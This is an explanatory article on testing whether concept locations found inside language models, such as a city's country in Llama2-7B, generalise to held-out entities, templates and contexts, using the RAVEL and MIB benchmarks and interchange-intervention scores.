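# Testing whether a concept located inside a language model is still found there for new entities, prompt templates and contexts

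## What it means to locate a concept inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given "Paris is in the continent of", a good model continues with "Europe". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains how the computation inside the network produces such outputs. Much of this research is localisation, which means finding the part of the network's internal state that carries one concept, such as a city's continent as distinct from its language. If researchers have found the right part, they can change the model's answer by changing that part. A localisation also implies that the same part carries the concept for cities nobody has tried, which may not be true. Researchers therefore test it on cities, people and phrasings that were not used in the search.

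Two benchmarks supply much of the material for such tests. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collects thousands of entities and questions about them, and compares the common localisation methods on this data. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a wider benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

### Tokens, layers and activations

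Before a model processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The tokeniser for Llama2-7B, the open Meta model Huang and colleagues used in their experiments, splits "Paris" into more than one token, the last of which is "is".

The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, and at each one it computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. Each vector is called an activation, so a prompt of ten tokens produces 320 activations. Researchers in this area loosely call each number in an activation a neuron.

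Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Everything the heads and feed-forward networks contribute has to pass through this stream, so Huang and colleagues treat it as a bottleneck and search only there.

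In these models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. The model therefore computes the same activation at the last token of "Paris" in "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is in the country of". Whatever later tokens take from that activation to answer either question must already be in it. The same activation holds the city's continent, country and language (or whatever the model uses to work them out), and a method has to separate them.

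### Entities, attributes and templates

An entity is the thing a prompt asks about. Huang and colleagues use five types: 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, and several hundred each of verbs, physical objects and occupations. All entities of a type have the same attributes, and each entity has its own value for each attribute. For cities the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone; for laureates they include the prize field and the birth year. Each name must refer to only one entity. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), which reuses the city data, drops names like Amsterdam because there is one in the Netherlands and one in the United States.

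A prompt template is a fixed phrasing with a slot for the entity, such as "{E} is a city in the continent of". Some templates look like a database record in JSON, a format for structured data, and some put a solved example before the question. There are 150 templates for cities. Huang and colleagues also took sentences from Wikipedia that mention an entity but contain no query. All the text around the entity, including any solved example, is its context.

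The attributes of a city are not independent. Its country determines its continent, but not the reverse, and its time zone makes its country easy to guess. A classifier that correctly predicts the continent from some part of an activation may therefore be using information about the continent itself, or it may be inferring the continent from information about the country.

### The three parts of a location

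Researchers who claim to have located an attribute specify a layer, a token position and a feature. The layer and position identify one activation, and the feature is the part of that activation that carries the attribute.

Mueller and colleagues make "part" precise by mapping the activation into new coordinates with an invertible function, which they call a featurizer. A feature is a chosen set of those coordinates. If the featurizer leaves the activation unchanged, the feature is a group of neurons. If the featurizer rotates the activation, the feature is a group of directions, each of which may combine all 4,096 neurons. This definition is concrete enough to use in a competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which required each team to upload a trained featurizer, its inverse, and a list of the coordinates said to hold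 the attribute.

Huang and colleagues use the last token of the entity as the position, since earlier research suggests that the model gathers its information about the entity there. They call this a simplification because an attribute may well spread over several tokens or layers.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

Finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the answer. The standard method is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, which uses a base prompt, whose answer should change, and a source prompt, which supplies the new value. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". These prompts could be used to test a claim that the continent feature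 is at a particular layer.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store the activation at that layer for the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on the base prompt up to the same layer, and take the activation for the last token of "Paris".
3. Overwrite the feature in the Paris activation with the value it has in the Tokyo activation. Leave the rest of the Paris activation alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and read off the next word.

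If the model now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", this is evidence that the feature carries the continent. The source prompt doesn't mention Asia or continents, so the answer must come from what the model computed about Tokyo.

This result alone is weak evidence that the feature encodes only the continent, because overwriting the whole activation could also produce "Asia" by turning Paris into Tokyo. The same intervention therefore has to be repeated on a prompt about another attribute, "People in Paris speak", where the answer should stay "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the feature encodes more than the continent. The benchmark gives separate scores for changing the target attribute (Cause) and preserving the others (Iso).

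Mueller and colleagues express both requirements through a small hypothetical program. Three variables store the city's country, continent and language, and a fourth records which of them the prompt queries. The program outputs the queried one, so replacing the continent variable changes the output only when the prompt queries the continent. An interchange intervention supports the claimed location when it has the same effect, or lack of effect, on the language model's answer as replacing the variable has on the program's output.

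The rule has odd consequences for attributes that depend on each other. If researchers replace only Paris's country with Tokyo's, the model should place Paris in Japan when prompted for its country and in Europe when prompted for its continent, although no city could be in both. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may not keep two attributes separable, in which case no feature can fully satisfy both requirements. They treat this as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

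### The formula for the swap

When the feature is a set of directions, step 3 comes down to one line:

new activation = (I − WᵀW) · base activation + WᵀW · source activation

Here W is a matrix with k rows, one for each direction in the feature, and as many columns as the activation has numbers. Its rows are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others), so WWᵀ = I. Multiplying an activation by W gives its k coordinates along these directions, which are the value of the feature. Multiplying the activation by WᵀW keeps the part that lies in the subspace spanned by the rows and removes the rest. Multiplying it by I − WᵀW removes that part and keeps the rest.

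We can check the formula by multiplying both sides by W. The first term vanishes because W − WWᵀW = 0, and the second becomes W times the source activation, so the feature now has exactly its source value. Along any direction perpendicular to the rows of W, the new activation equals the base activation. With k = 4,096, the formula would replace the entire activation. Huang and colleagues tried sizes of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048.

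*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why to use directions instead of swapping neurons, with a network small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees: h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. It outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8.

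Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we try to transfer the first input. The output should be "true", since both inputs would then be 1. Swapping the neuron h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". If W is instead the single row (0.94, 0.34), the formula gives hidden neurons of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the output is "true". The network does store the first input, but in a direction that runs across both neurons, so swapping h₁ alone does not transfer it.

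Copying values from a source prompt also keeps them realistic. Most values one could write into an activation never occur on any input, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. A value copied from the Tokyo prompt does occur, but combining Tokyo's continent with the rest of Paris may still give a vector that no prompt produces, which limits what any single swap can show.

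### How the methods choose a feature

Researchers usually choose the layer and the position by trying several. Huang and colleagues fit every method at each of the 32 layers, and Mueller and colleagues also try a few hand-picked token positions. The methods differ in how they find the feature and what kind of supervision they need.

A probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts the attribute from the activation. It is trained on activations labeled with the attribute, such as whether a city is in Europe or Asia. Huang and colleagues use an adversarial version to find a feature. They search for the k-dimensional subspace whose deletion from the activations most hurts a classifier trained to predict the continent from what remains, and they take that subspace as the feature. Training never involves running the model on a changed activation, so a probe can pick up information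 that the model never uses.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is classed as unsupervised because it finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most without using labels. These directions replace the neurons as coordinates, but PCA doesn't identify which of them represent the continent. To choose among them, Huang and colleagues use attribute labels to train a linear classifier on the components, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They keep the components whose weights stay above a threshold.

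A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few units from a large learned dictionary. Huang and colleagues trained theirs, with 16,384 units, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type, and selected units with the same kind of classifier they used for PCA. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so passing an activation through it alters the activation even without a swap. PCA is a rotation, so it has no such error. Mueller and colleagues used existing public SAEs and selected units with a learned mask instead of a classifier. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies the same mask-based selection to a newer unsupervised method.

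The learned mask can also be used on its own, a method called binary masking or DBM. In its simplest form, it keeps the neurons as they are and learns which ones to swap. Each neuron gets a number between 0 and 1, the share of the source value in the mixture. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers until the model, running on the mixed activation, outputs the source city's value. A penalty keeps the set of swapped neurons small, and towards the end of training every number settles near 0 or 1. The training labels are counterfactual, meaning they give the answer the model should output after the swap. For Paris with Tokyo's continent, the label is "Asia".

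Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the paper with the toy network, uses the same counterfactual labels but learns directions. It adjusts W by gradient descent while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The original version learned a complete rotation of the activation; Huang and colleagues save computation by learning only the k rows they need. The researcher has to choose the size k, although *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that learns it together with the rotation. The researcher also has to choose the site, meaning the layer and position. *PLOT* (2026) describes DAS as powerful once somebody has proposed a site.

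Ordinary DAS trains only for the change from "Europe" to "Asia" and does not penalise a subspace that also changes the language. Huang and colleagues propose multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds training examples for all the other attributes. In these examples, the correct answer after the swap is the base city's own value, such as "French" for the language of Paris. MDAS minimises the error on the target attribute plus the average error on the others. It needs the most supervision of these methods because its training data must include the value of every attribute that should stay the same.

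PCA, SAEs and DAS all produce linear features, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines as features whose value is the projection of the activation onto a line. Newer entries drop this restriction. Arad and colleagues report that two non-linear extensions of DAS raised the scores on the city task considerably, but warn that a sufficiently flexible featurizer can find almost any feature, including one that the model does not have.

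### Why a location is a general claim

The claim that "the model stores a city's country at layer 16, on the last token of the name, in this subspace" applies to every city whose country the model has learned. Huang and colleagues list generality as one of four requirements for an interpretability method, meaning that a component's effects should carry over to similar inputs that the model answers correctly. Correct answers are required because, if the model puts a small town in the wrong country, a failed swap on that town is not evidence against the location. They therefore keep the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B does best, which for cities leaves 800 names and an accuracy of 97.1%.

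Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a philosophical reason to insist on this. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, they hold that an explanation should let us predict what would happen if things were different. They also list three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful swap bears on all three, since the altered activation misrepresents Paris as Asian and the model answers accordingly. But swapping Paris and Tokyo shows what would happen for only one pair of cities, while the claim covers every pair.

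Success on the cities used to find the feature is weak evidence because the search has so much freedom. With k = 128, W contains 524,288 adjustable numbers, and there are only a few hundred cities to fit. If a linear probe is given one activation per city, and there are fewer cities than the 4,096 dimensions, some linear function can generally assign the cities any set of values. A probe could therefore score perfectly on its training cities even if their countries had been shuffled at random. An accidental fit is less likely with DAS and masking, because the swapped values must also push the later layers towards the right answer, but it is still possible.

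A subspace can also score perfectly without storing the concept itself, as Geiger and colleagues found in their 2023 experiments. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that behaved in every test as if it stored the relation between the two words. Closer analysis showed that it stored the words themselves, from which the relation could be worked out. Similarly, a supposed country feature could store the identity of the city, from which the country could be worked out only for the cities used in the search. Swaps among those cities would give the same results as they would for a real country feature. Testing the feature on a city outside that set would reveal the difference.

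## Dividing entities, templates and contexts into training and test sets

To test a feature on new cities, researchers have to set some cities aside before they look for the feature. They usually fit it on a training set, choose settings such as its size k on a development set, and evaluate it once on a test set at the end.

An interchange intervention uses two cities, a base and a source, so the cities have to be divided into training and test sets before they are paired. With 400 cities, there are 159,600 ordered pairs. If someone trained on a random half of these pairs, every city would appear in about 400 of them, and the test half would contain no new cities.

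The source city is the most important one to keep out of the training set, because the swap writes in that city's value. If Tokyo is a training city, a feature that has only memorised Tokyo can still change Paris's continent to Asia, whether or not Paris is new. Pairing a new base city with a source city from the training set tests whether the swapped value works inside an unfamiliar activation, so it should get a separate score.

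### RAVEL's two splits

Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways, by entity and by template. For the entity split, they randomly put half of the entities of each type into training, a quarter into development and a quarter into test, and used the same templates in all three sets. For the template split, which they call Context, they divided the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and used the same entities in all three sets. Cities have the most templates; laureates have 100, verbs and physical objects 60 each, and occupations 50.

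The experiments use a reduced version of the data for Llama2-7B, with the 800 cities and 90 city templates that the model handles best. A quarter of the cities gives a reasonable test set of 200. The 90 templates cover six attributes, an average of 15 each, so a typical attribute has only about four test templates. The template split has 33,000 test pairs for cities, but the pairs for each attribute reuse those few phrasings, so they provide little evidence about other phrasings.

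Scores on the two splits are hard to compare. A method trains on half the cities and all the templates in the entity split, but on all the cities and half the templates in the template split. A difference between the scores could therefore come from either the training data or the test set. Neither split has a test set that combines cities and templates seen in training, which researchers would need to calculate a generalisation gap.

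Entities that share a name can also cause problems if they are split between the training and test sets. RAVEL's full city list has three Amsterdams, one Dutch and two American, and all three are in the training set. If one were in the test set instead, the model would receive the same name in training and in testing, with a different correct answer.

### What MIB holds out

Mueller and colleagues give most of MIB's tasks two test sets. Researchers can use the public one for quick checks while developing a method. The private one is hidden, and teams must upload their trained featurizers to be scored on it. This stops teams from tuning their methods on the private examples, but those examples test generalisation to new entities only if they contain entities that are absent from the training set.

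One task, indirect object identification, uses unfinished sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. In one of them, Nick and John are at a car dealership, Nick offers somebody a nail, and the right answer is "John". Mueller and colleagues sorted 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four groups with no overlap, and generated the training, validation, public test and private test sentences from one group each. In an earlier version of the paper, they claimed only that the names and objects in the private test set were new.

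Testing a feature on sentences that have both new names and a new template is demanding. But if the feature works on the training sentences and fails on the test sentences, the result doesn't show whether the cause is the names, the template, or the combination.

Mueller and colleagues do not say whether MIB's RAVEL task holds out cities, templates or both. They describe the three attributes, the source prompts and the filtering, but not which cities or templates went into which set. They report 100,000 training examples, 16,000 validation examples and 1,000 test examples, with no separate figure for a private test set. These are counts of examples, so the same few hundred cities could appear in every set.

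The data files have not settled the question either. A Hugging Face user, yiksiu, posted RAVEL data in MIB's format as *mib_ravel*, with 7,720 training rows and about 21,700 rows each for validation and testing. This cannot be the division in the paper, since the test set is larger than the training set. But the rows have separate columns for the city and the template, so anyone who has the official files in this format can list the cities and templates in each set and look for overlap, including the source cities and the cities in solved examples. Without that check, a score on MIB's RAVEL task may show only that a feature works for new pairs.

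### Familiar countries

A random entity split may put Lyon in the test set but leave many other French cities in the training set. The answer "France" then already appears in training, and the feature only needs to group Lyon with those cities.

A test city usually shares its country with at least one training city. If a country has m cities and one is in the test set, each of the others has about an even chance of being in training, so the probability that none of them is there is (1/2)^(m−1). RAVEL's 3,552 cities are in 158 countries, or about 22 per country, and for a country of that size the probability is about one in two million. The 800-city version averages about five cities per country, if every country is still represented, and the probability is one in 16. Large countries such as the United States and China supply many of the cities, so a typical test city shares its country with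 even more training cities than these averages suggest.

The same random split is a much harder test for verbs than for physical objects. Huang and colleagues list 986 verbs with 986 different past tenses, so every test verb requires an answer that never occurred in training. Physical objects have only two textures, "soft" and "hard", and both are certain to occur in training. RAVEL's overall score averages over all five entity types, so it combines tests whose answers occurred in training with tests whose answers did not.

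The random entity split is still useful because it rules out a feature that only recognises its 400 training cities one by one. Such a feature would fail on a held-out city such as Lyon. However, the split can't distinguish a general code for countries from a set of separate detectors, one for each country in the training data.

### Templates that differ less than they seem

Text after a city's name can't affect the activation at the name's last token, so two templates that both start with the city produce exactly the same activation there. Huang and colleagues have a JSON template for continents and another for latitudes that are identical up to the end of the city's name, so these also produce the same activation.

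If a held-out template differs from the training templates only in the text after the city, researchers are testing the feature on activations already used to find it. The test shows whether later tokens still use the swapped value in the same way. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the feature is in the same place when the activation itself changes. To test that, researchers need held-out templates with different text before the city.

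Templates can also be near-copies of each other. In *mib ravel*, one template is "city to country: Toronto is in Canada. %s is in", where %s marks the slot. Others differ only in the example, which uses Tokyo, Rome, Paris, Bangkok or one of several other cities. Two of RAVEL's color templates for physical objects have the same first example, an apple, and differ only in the second. A random template split will often put one version in the training set and another in the test set, where it counts as a new phrasing. Researchers can avoid this by grouping templates that share wording and holding out whole groups. For instance, they could train on ordinary sentences and test on JSON records.

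### Cities inside the templates

Solved examples in the templates cause another problem for the entity split. Because all three sets use the same templates, a template that begins with "Toronto is in Canada" will appear in training even if Toronto is a test city. When Toronto also fills the slot, the model can copy the answer from a few words earlier. In *mib ravel*, Rome appears both in a solved example and as a city in the slot.

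The Toronto example affects many pairs that don't include Toronto, because it contains the word "Canada". Suppose the source city is Montreal and the base prompt contains this example. The expected answer after the swap is "Canada", which is already in the prompt. If the swap only disrupts the model's computation, the model may copy "Canada" from the example, and the swap will appear to have worked.

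Some labels in *mib ravel* suggest that models copy in this way. Jatai is in Brazil, but its label is "Malaysia" in a prompt whose example is Kuala Lumpur. Pita, a town in Guinea, has the label "Italy" after an example about Rome. These look like the answers of a model that repeated the example's country, although the errors may have another cause.

The simplest remedy is to choose a few cities for the solved examples and exclude them from all three sets. Researchers should also drop any pair whose expected answer is already in the base prompt. Prompts without examples avoid the problem, but the model may answer fewer of them correctly.

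### Filtering for correct answers

Huang and colleagues chose the 800 cities and 90 templates by ranking the cities by the model's accuracy over all templates, and the templates by its accuracy over all cities. The model was at least 94.3% accurate on the entities and templates they kept for every entity type, so its own mistakes can explain few of the failed swaps.

But filtering narrows the claim. The 800 cities are less than a quarter of the original list and presumably the better-known ones. A high score on them doesn't show whether the feature also works for a small town whose country the model knows but doesn't always output.

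The ranking also favours cities that the model gets right in every template, including the test templates. These cities may well have unusually stable activations. If so, a feature that generalises across templates for these 800 cities could do worse on a city that the model gets right in half of the templates.

Mueller and colleagues filter individual examples instead of whole cities, dropping an example if the model answers either the base or the source prompt incorrectly. Llama-3.1 8B answers 66.5% of their RAVEL prompts correctly and Gemma-2 2B answers 70.5%. If errors on the two prompts were independent, about 44% of the pairs with two queries would remain for Llama and 50% for Gemma. This method can keep an obscure city in the one template where the model gets it right. But it also gives each model its own test set, so one model may score higher than another because its remaining cities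 are easier. To compare models fairly, researchers can use only the examples that all of them answer correctly.

The labels used for filtering must be factually correct. If they were a model's own answers, a filter would keep "Jatai is in Malaysia" as a correct example. Ambiguous names make this problem worse. In *mib ravel*, Durango is labelled "Colorado" in one prompt and "Mexico" in another, and both places have a Durango.

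A useful report would give the number of cities the filter removed and separate scores for cities the model always gets right and cities it usually gets right.

### Choosing the layer on the test set

A split also fails its purpose if researchers use the test set to make decisions. Huang and colleagues write in their main text that they evaluated every method at every layer and reported the highest score on the test splits. In their appendix, they write that they chose the hyperparameters on the development set and used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types.

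Both descriptions seem to refer to the same numbers. The appendix gives PCA scores of 38.7, 36.0, 41.3, 43.3 and 38.1 for the five entity types in the entity split, which average to the 39.5 in the main results. Layers 16 and 7 may have happened to be the best on the test data, or one description may be inaccurate, but the paper doesn't resolve this.

The difference matters because the highest of 32 scores is partly luck. If all 32 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors above its true value. With 200 test cities and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points if each city counts as one observation, so the best layer would look about seven points better than it is. The real inflation is probably much smaller, since neighbouring layers have similar activations and many layers are clearly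 worse than the best one. It also raises every method's score, so it should distort the ranking less than the scores.

Researchers can use the development set to choose the layer, the token position and k, and then evaluate those choices once on the test set. Mueller and colleagues report both the result for the best layer and the average over layers. The average doesn't depend on choosing a layer, although they still choose the best token position at each one.

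Unsupervised methods need their own precautions. Huang and colleagues estimated the mean and variance for PCA from the training set alone, and trained their sparse autoencoders on sentences that each mention a training entity. The public autoencoders in MIB learned from general text, which must have included many of the test cities. This leak is weaker than the others because the text had no attribute labels.

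### Holding out whole countries

To test whether a feature has a general code for countries, researchers can put every French city in the test set and remove "France" from the solved examples, so that no training example has France as its answer. If swapping in the feature's value from Lyon still makes the model place Tokyo in France, the result can't be due to a separate detector for French cities learned from the training examples.

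Holding out attribute values works only for attributes with many values. RAVEL has 158 countries and 159 languages but only six continents, so holding out Europe removes a large part of the data. With only two textures, holding out "soft" leaves only "hard", so there is no different value to swap in during training.

Removing a country's cities from the training set does not necessarily remove their continent or language. If researchers remove all French cities, the set still has other cities in Europe and other cities where people speak French, such as Abidjan. To make the language new in the test as well as the country, they would have to remove French-speaking cities in several countries.

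The number of countries also limits the precision of the result. Thirty French cities all test the same new country, so they provide much less evidence than 30 independent cases. A common solution is to divide the countries into five groups and repeat the search five times, leaving out a different group each time. Huang and colleagues trained a 128-dimensional DAS feature on 1,000 examples in about 50 seconds. At that speed, five searches with 30,000 examples each would take about two hours for one attribute at one layer, and about 67 hours for all 32 layers. Choosing the layer first, on development countries, takes much less time.

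For latitude and longitude, the equivalent is to hold out a region. Huang and colleagues accept a latitude answer within two degrees of the true one, which is more than 200 kilometres, so the same answer can be accepted for a test city and a training city close to it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places. To deal with this problem, they ran one test that left out all the places in a country or state during training. The probes put these places in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates.

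If the feature fails on a new country, it may be a set of memorised detectors, or the model may represent each country in its own direction, with no shared code. In the second case, a search without French cities could not have found the direction for France. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but either would contradict the claim that the feature works for any country.

### Holding out cities and templates together

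A feature might work for a new city in a familiar template, and for a familiar city in a new template, but fail when both are new. Researchers can test all these cases with one search if they divide both the cities and the templates into training and test sets.

Take 800 cities and an attribute with 16 templates, which make 12,800 prompts. RAVEL's proportions give 400 cities and 8 templates for training, and 200 cities and 4 templates for testing. The prompts then fall into these groups:

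- 3,200 with training cities in training templates
- 1,600 with test cities in training templates
- 1,600 with training cities in test templates
- 800 with test cities in test templates

The rest belong to the development set. Researchers fit the feature on most of the 3,200 and hold out a few hundred as a baseline. Every score comes from the same feature, so the drop in score from the baseline to each other group is a generalisation gap.

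This split leaves only a quarter of the prompts for training and only one in 16 for testing both changes at once. If researchers also hold out whole countries and whole groups of similar templates, the set that tests both changes may shrink to a few dozen prompts. With so few templates per attribute, it may be better to write more of them than to divide the existing ones further.

### Using ordinary text

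Most templates are designed to make a model state an attribute, so a feature could work only in prompts that ask for one. RAVEL's Wikipedia sentences can be used to test this because they contain no query. They can serve as source prompts but not as base prompts, because a base prompt needs a correct next word to compare with the model's answer.

In MIB's RAVEL task, half of the source prompts are Wikipedia sentences and the other half query a different attribute from the base prompt. Mueller and colleagues describe the Wikipedia half as harder, and their scores on it were generally lower. One advantage of the Wikipedia sentences is that they have no answer to copy. When a source prompt queries an attribute, the model may have worked out the answer by the last token, and a swap at that position could copy it.

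Ordinary sentences are harder to control than templates. One source sentence in *mib ravel* describes "a French pianist born in Bizerte, Tunisia". When the model reaches "Bizerte", it has already processed "French" but not "Tunisia". If the swap then produces "France", the cause may be the sentence rather than the feature. A sentence that mentions Tunisia before Bizerte, by contrast, supplies the expected answer. Researchers can sort the sentences by whether the words before the city support its country, contradict it, or do neither.

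Researchers also can't use such a sentence to check directly whether the model knows the city's country, because nothing in it requires an answer. They have to check with ordinary query prompts and assume that the knowledge carries over. To test new contexts, they must keep the test sentences out of the training set. To test new cities, they should make sure that no training sentence mentions a test city, since such a mention is easy to overlook when a sentence names several places.

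The table below compares these splits. Filtering by accuracy and choosing the layer on the test set can affect any of them.

| Split | Question it answers | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Does the feature work for new combinations of known cities? | Every city and every template |
| Random cities (RAVEL's entity split) | Does it work for new cities, mostly in known countries? | Other cities in the same country; cities in solved examples |
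| Random templates (RAVEL's template split) | Does it work for known cities in new phrasings? | Near-copies of training templates; identical activations when the text up to the city is the same |
| New names, objects, places and templates (MIB's indirect-object task) | Does it work when all of these change at once? | The shared sentence pattern |
| MIB's RAVEL task, split undocumented | Does it work for new examples? | Possibly every city and every template |
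| Whole countries | Does it work for a country that was never an answer in training? | The continent and language, through neighbouring countries |
| New cities in new templates | Does it work when both change? | Known countries and near-copies of templates, unless researchers hold these out too |
| New Wikipedia sentences as source prompts | Does it carry the value when the source prompt has no query? | Words before the city that reveal its country; known cities, unless researchers hold these out too |

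## Scoring a location on held-out cases

After setting aside cities and templates for testing, researchers have to pair them up, run the interventions, and reduce thousands of answers to a few scores. Many published scores are between 40 and 60 out of 100, and these are easy to misread because a feature with no effect scores about 50 on the usual scale.

### Building the test pairs

Huang and colleagues define a test case by a base prompt, a source prompt, a target attribute and the correct answer after the swap. The source prompt can be a query or one of the Wikipedia sentences. The correct answer is the source entity's value if the base prompt queries the target attribute, and the base entity's value otherwise.

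Suppose the target attribute is the country, the base city is Paris and the source city is Tokyo:

| Base prompt | Source prompt | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | Tokyo is a large city | Japan | Cause |
| Paris is in the country of | People in Tokyo speak | Japan | Cause |
| Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo is a large city | Europe | Iso |
| People in Paris speak | Tokyo is a large city | French | Iso |

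A pair is informative only if the two cities differ in the attribute that the base prompt queries. If the source city were Lyon, the correct country would be "France" with or without a swap, so a feature with no effect would pass. The same problem can inflate the Iso score. Swapping the entire activation of Paris for that of Berlin should leave the continent unchanged because both cities are in Europe.

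Huang and colleagues do not say whether they removed such pairs from the Cause tests, but their scores suggest they removed most of them. Physical objects have only two textures, so at least half of randomly drawn pairs share one. If they had kept those pairs, a feature that rarely changes any answer should have a Cause score of about 50 or more for texture. Their sparse autoencoder feature left the other attributes unchanged 95.3% of the time on new objects, yet its Cause score was only 29.0.

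### The formulas

Let F be the feature and A the target attribute. Write answer(b, s) for the model's answer to base prompt b after F has taken its value from source prompt s. The scores are:

Cause(A, F) = the proportion of pairs with answer(b, s) = the source entity's value of A, where b queries A

Iso(A, F) = the average, over every other attribute B, of the proportion of pairs with answer(b, s) = the base entity's value of B, where b queries B

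Disentangle(A, F) = ½ × [Cause(A, F) + Iso(A, F)]

Papers usually multiply these scores by 100. *HyperDAS* (2025), which trains a second network to automate the search for features, also describes Cause and Iso as proportions of successful interventions. An intervention succeeds on Cause only if the model outputs the source's value. If that value is Japan and the swap makes the model place Paris in China, the intervention fails even though it changed the answer.

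Iso gives every other attribute equal weight, however many pairs test it. Cities have five attributes besides the country, so a country feature that always changes the language but none of the other four has an Iso score of 80. Researchers therefore need a separate score for each attribute. Huang and colleagues give these scores for cities in a grid, which shows, for example, that the continent feature found by one method also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

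Mueller and colleagues use one score for the city task, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It measures how often the language model agrees with the small program described earlier. For N pairs and a variable X:

IIA(X, F) = (1/N) × the number of pairs for which the model with F swapped and the program with X swapped give the same output

Their formula omits the division by N, but their tables report proportions. Swapping X changes the program's output only when the base prompt queries X, so IIA applies the same criteria as Cause and Iso. Since half of the base prompts query X, the result is close to a Disentangle score, but with two other attributes to preserve instead of five. Their table gives only the combined figure, so readers can't tell which half of the pairs a method failed on.

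Researchers also have to decide what counts as the model's answer. They can let the model generate text freely and look for the expected answer, or check only whether it ranks that answer above a list of alternatives. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) compares these rules on MIB's addition task, where the variable is whether the units digits carry a one. The same feature scored 46.3 with free generation and 71.3 when the only candidates were the sums with and without the carry. After many swaps, the model ranked the right sum above the other but generated a third number. The rules agreed closely when answers were single tokens, so the choice matters most for long answers.

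### Doing nothing and swapping everything

Suppose a feature consists of directions that the later layers don't use. Swapping it never changes an answer, so its Iso score equals the model's ordinary accuracy and its Cause score is about zero. Llama2-7B is 97.1% accurate on RAVEL's cities, so the feature's Disentangle score there would be about 49. The model's accuracy averages 95.4% over the five entity types, so a feature with no effect would get an overall RAVEL score of about 48.

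At the opposite extreme, researchers can swap the whole activation. If this completely turned Paris into Tokyo, the Cause score would be 100 and the Iso score near zero, so their mean would again be about 50. Huang and colleagues measured means of 40.5 on the entity split and 39.5 on the template split. The two scores therefore add up to only about 80, so the swap often fails to transfer the source entity's values. This is probably because they swap the activation of only one token at one layer. Earlier tokens of the name still belong to the base city, and later tokens may already have picked up information about the base city at lower layers.

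PCA's score of 39.5 on the entity split is therefore worse than the score for doing nothing, which the published table does not include. The best method, MDAS, scores 60.1 on the same split, about 12 points better than doing nothing.

In MIB's city task, leaving the activation unchanged would score 50 if the two cities in a pair always had different values for the targeted attribute when the base prompt queries it. The other half of the base prompts query a different attribute, so the correct answer stays the same, and Mueller and colleagues keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. Swapping the whole activation scored between 45 and 53 averaged over layers, and between 53 and 62 at the best layer. Scores above 50 could come from pairs of cities that share a continent or language, or from layers where the swap transfers some attributes but not others.

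DAS scored 67 for the country at the best layer of Gemma-2. This is only a third of the way from the score for doing nothing to a perfect score, so it doesn't mean that DAS succeeded in two thirds of cases.

The do-nothing level depends on the mix of test pairs, so it must be calculated for each task. In MIB's multiple-choice task, one variable is the position of the correct option. The source prompts change the position, the letters that label the options, or both. When only the letters change, the answer should stay the same, so a feature that does nothing is right a third of the time. In the addition task, half of the source prompts are random and leave the carry unchanged about half the time. The other half always change it, so doing nothing is right on about 25% of the pairs.

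### Random subspaces

Overwriting part of an activation can change the model's answer even if that part has nothing to do with the target attribute. To control for this, researchers can swap a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, at the same layer and token. When Muratore and Mathis did this on several MIB tasks, the random subspaces scored 33 for the position of the right option and 26 for the carry, almost the same as the 33 and 25 scored without any swap. For the carry in Gemma-2, DAS averaged 31 over layers, only five points more than the random subspaces.

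Swapping a random subspace changes the activation more when the subspace is larger. If the activation has d dimensions and the subspace has k, the subspace contains on average k/d of the squared distance between the base and source activations. In Llama2-7B, where d is 4,096, a random subspace of 128 dimensions contains about 3% of the squared distance, so swapping it will rarely change the answer. A random subspace of 2,048 dimensions contains about half, so swapping it might transfer a good deal of information about the source city.

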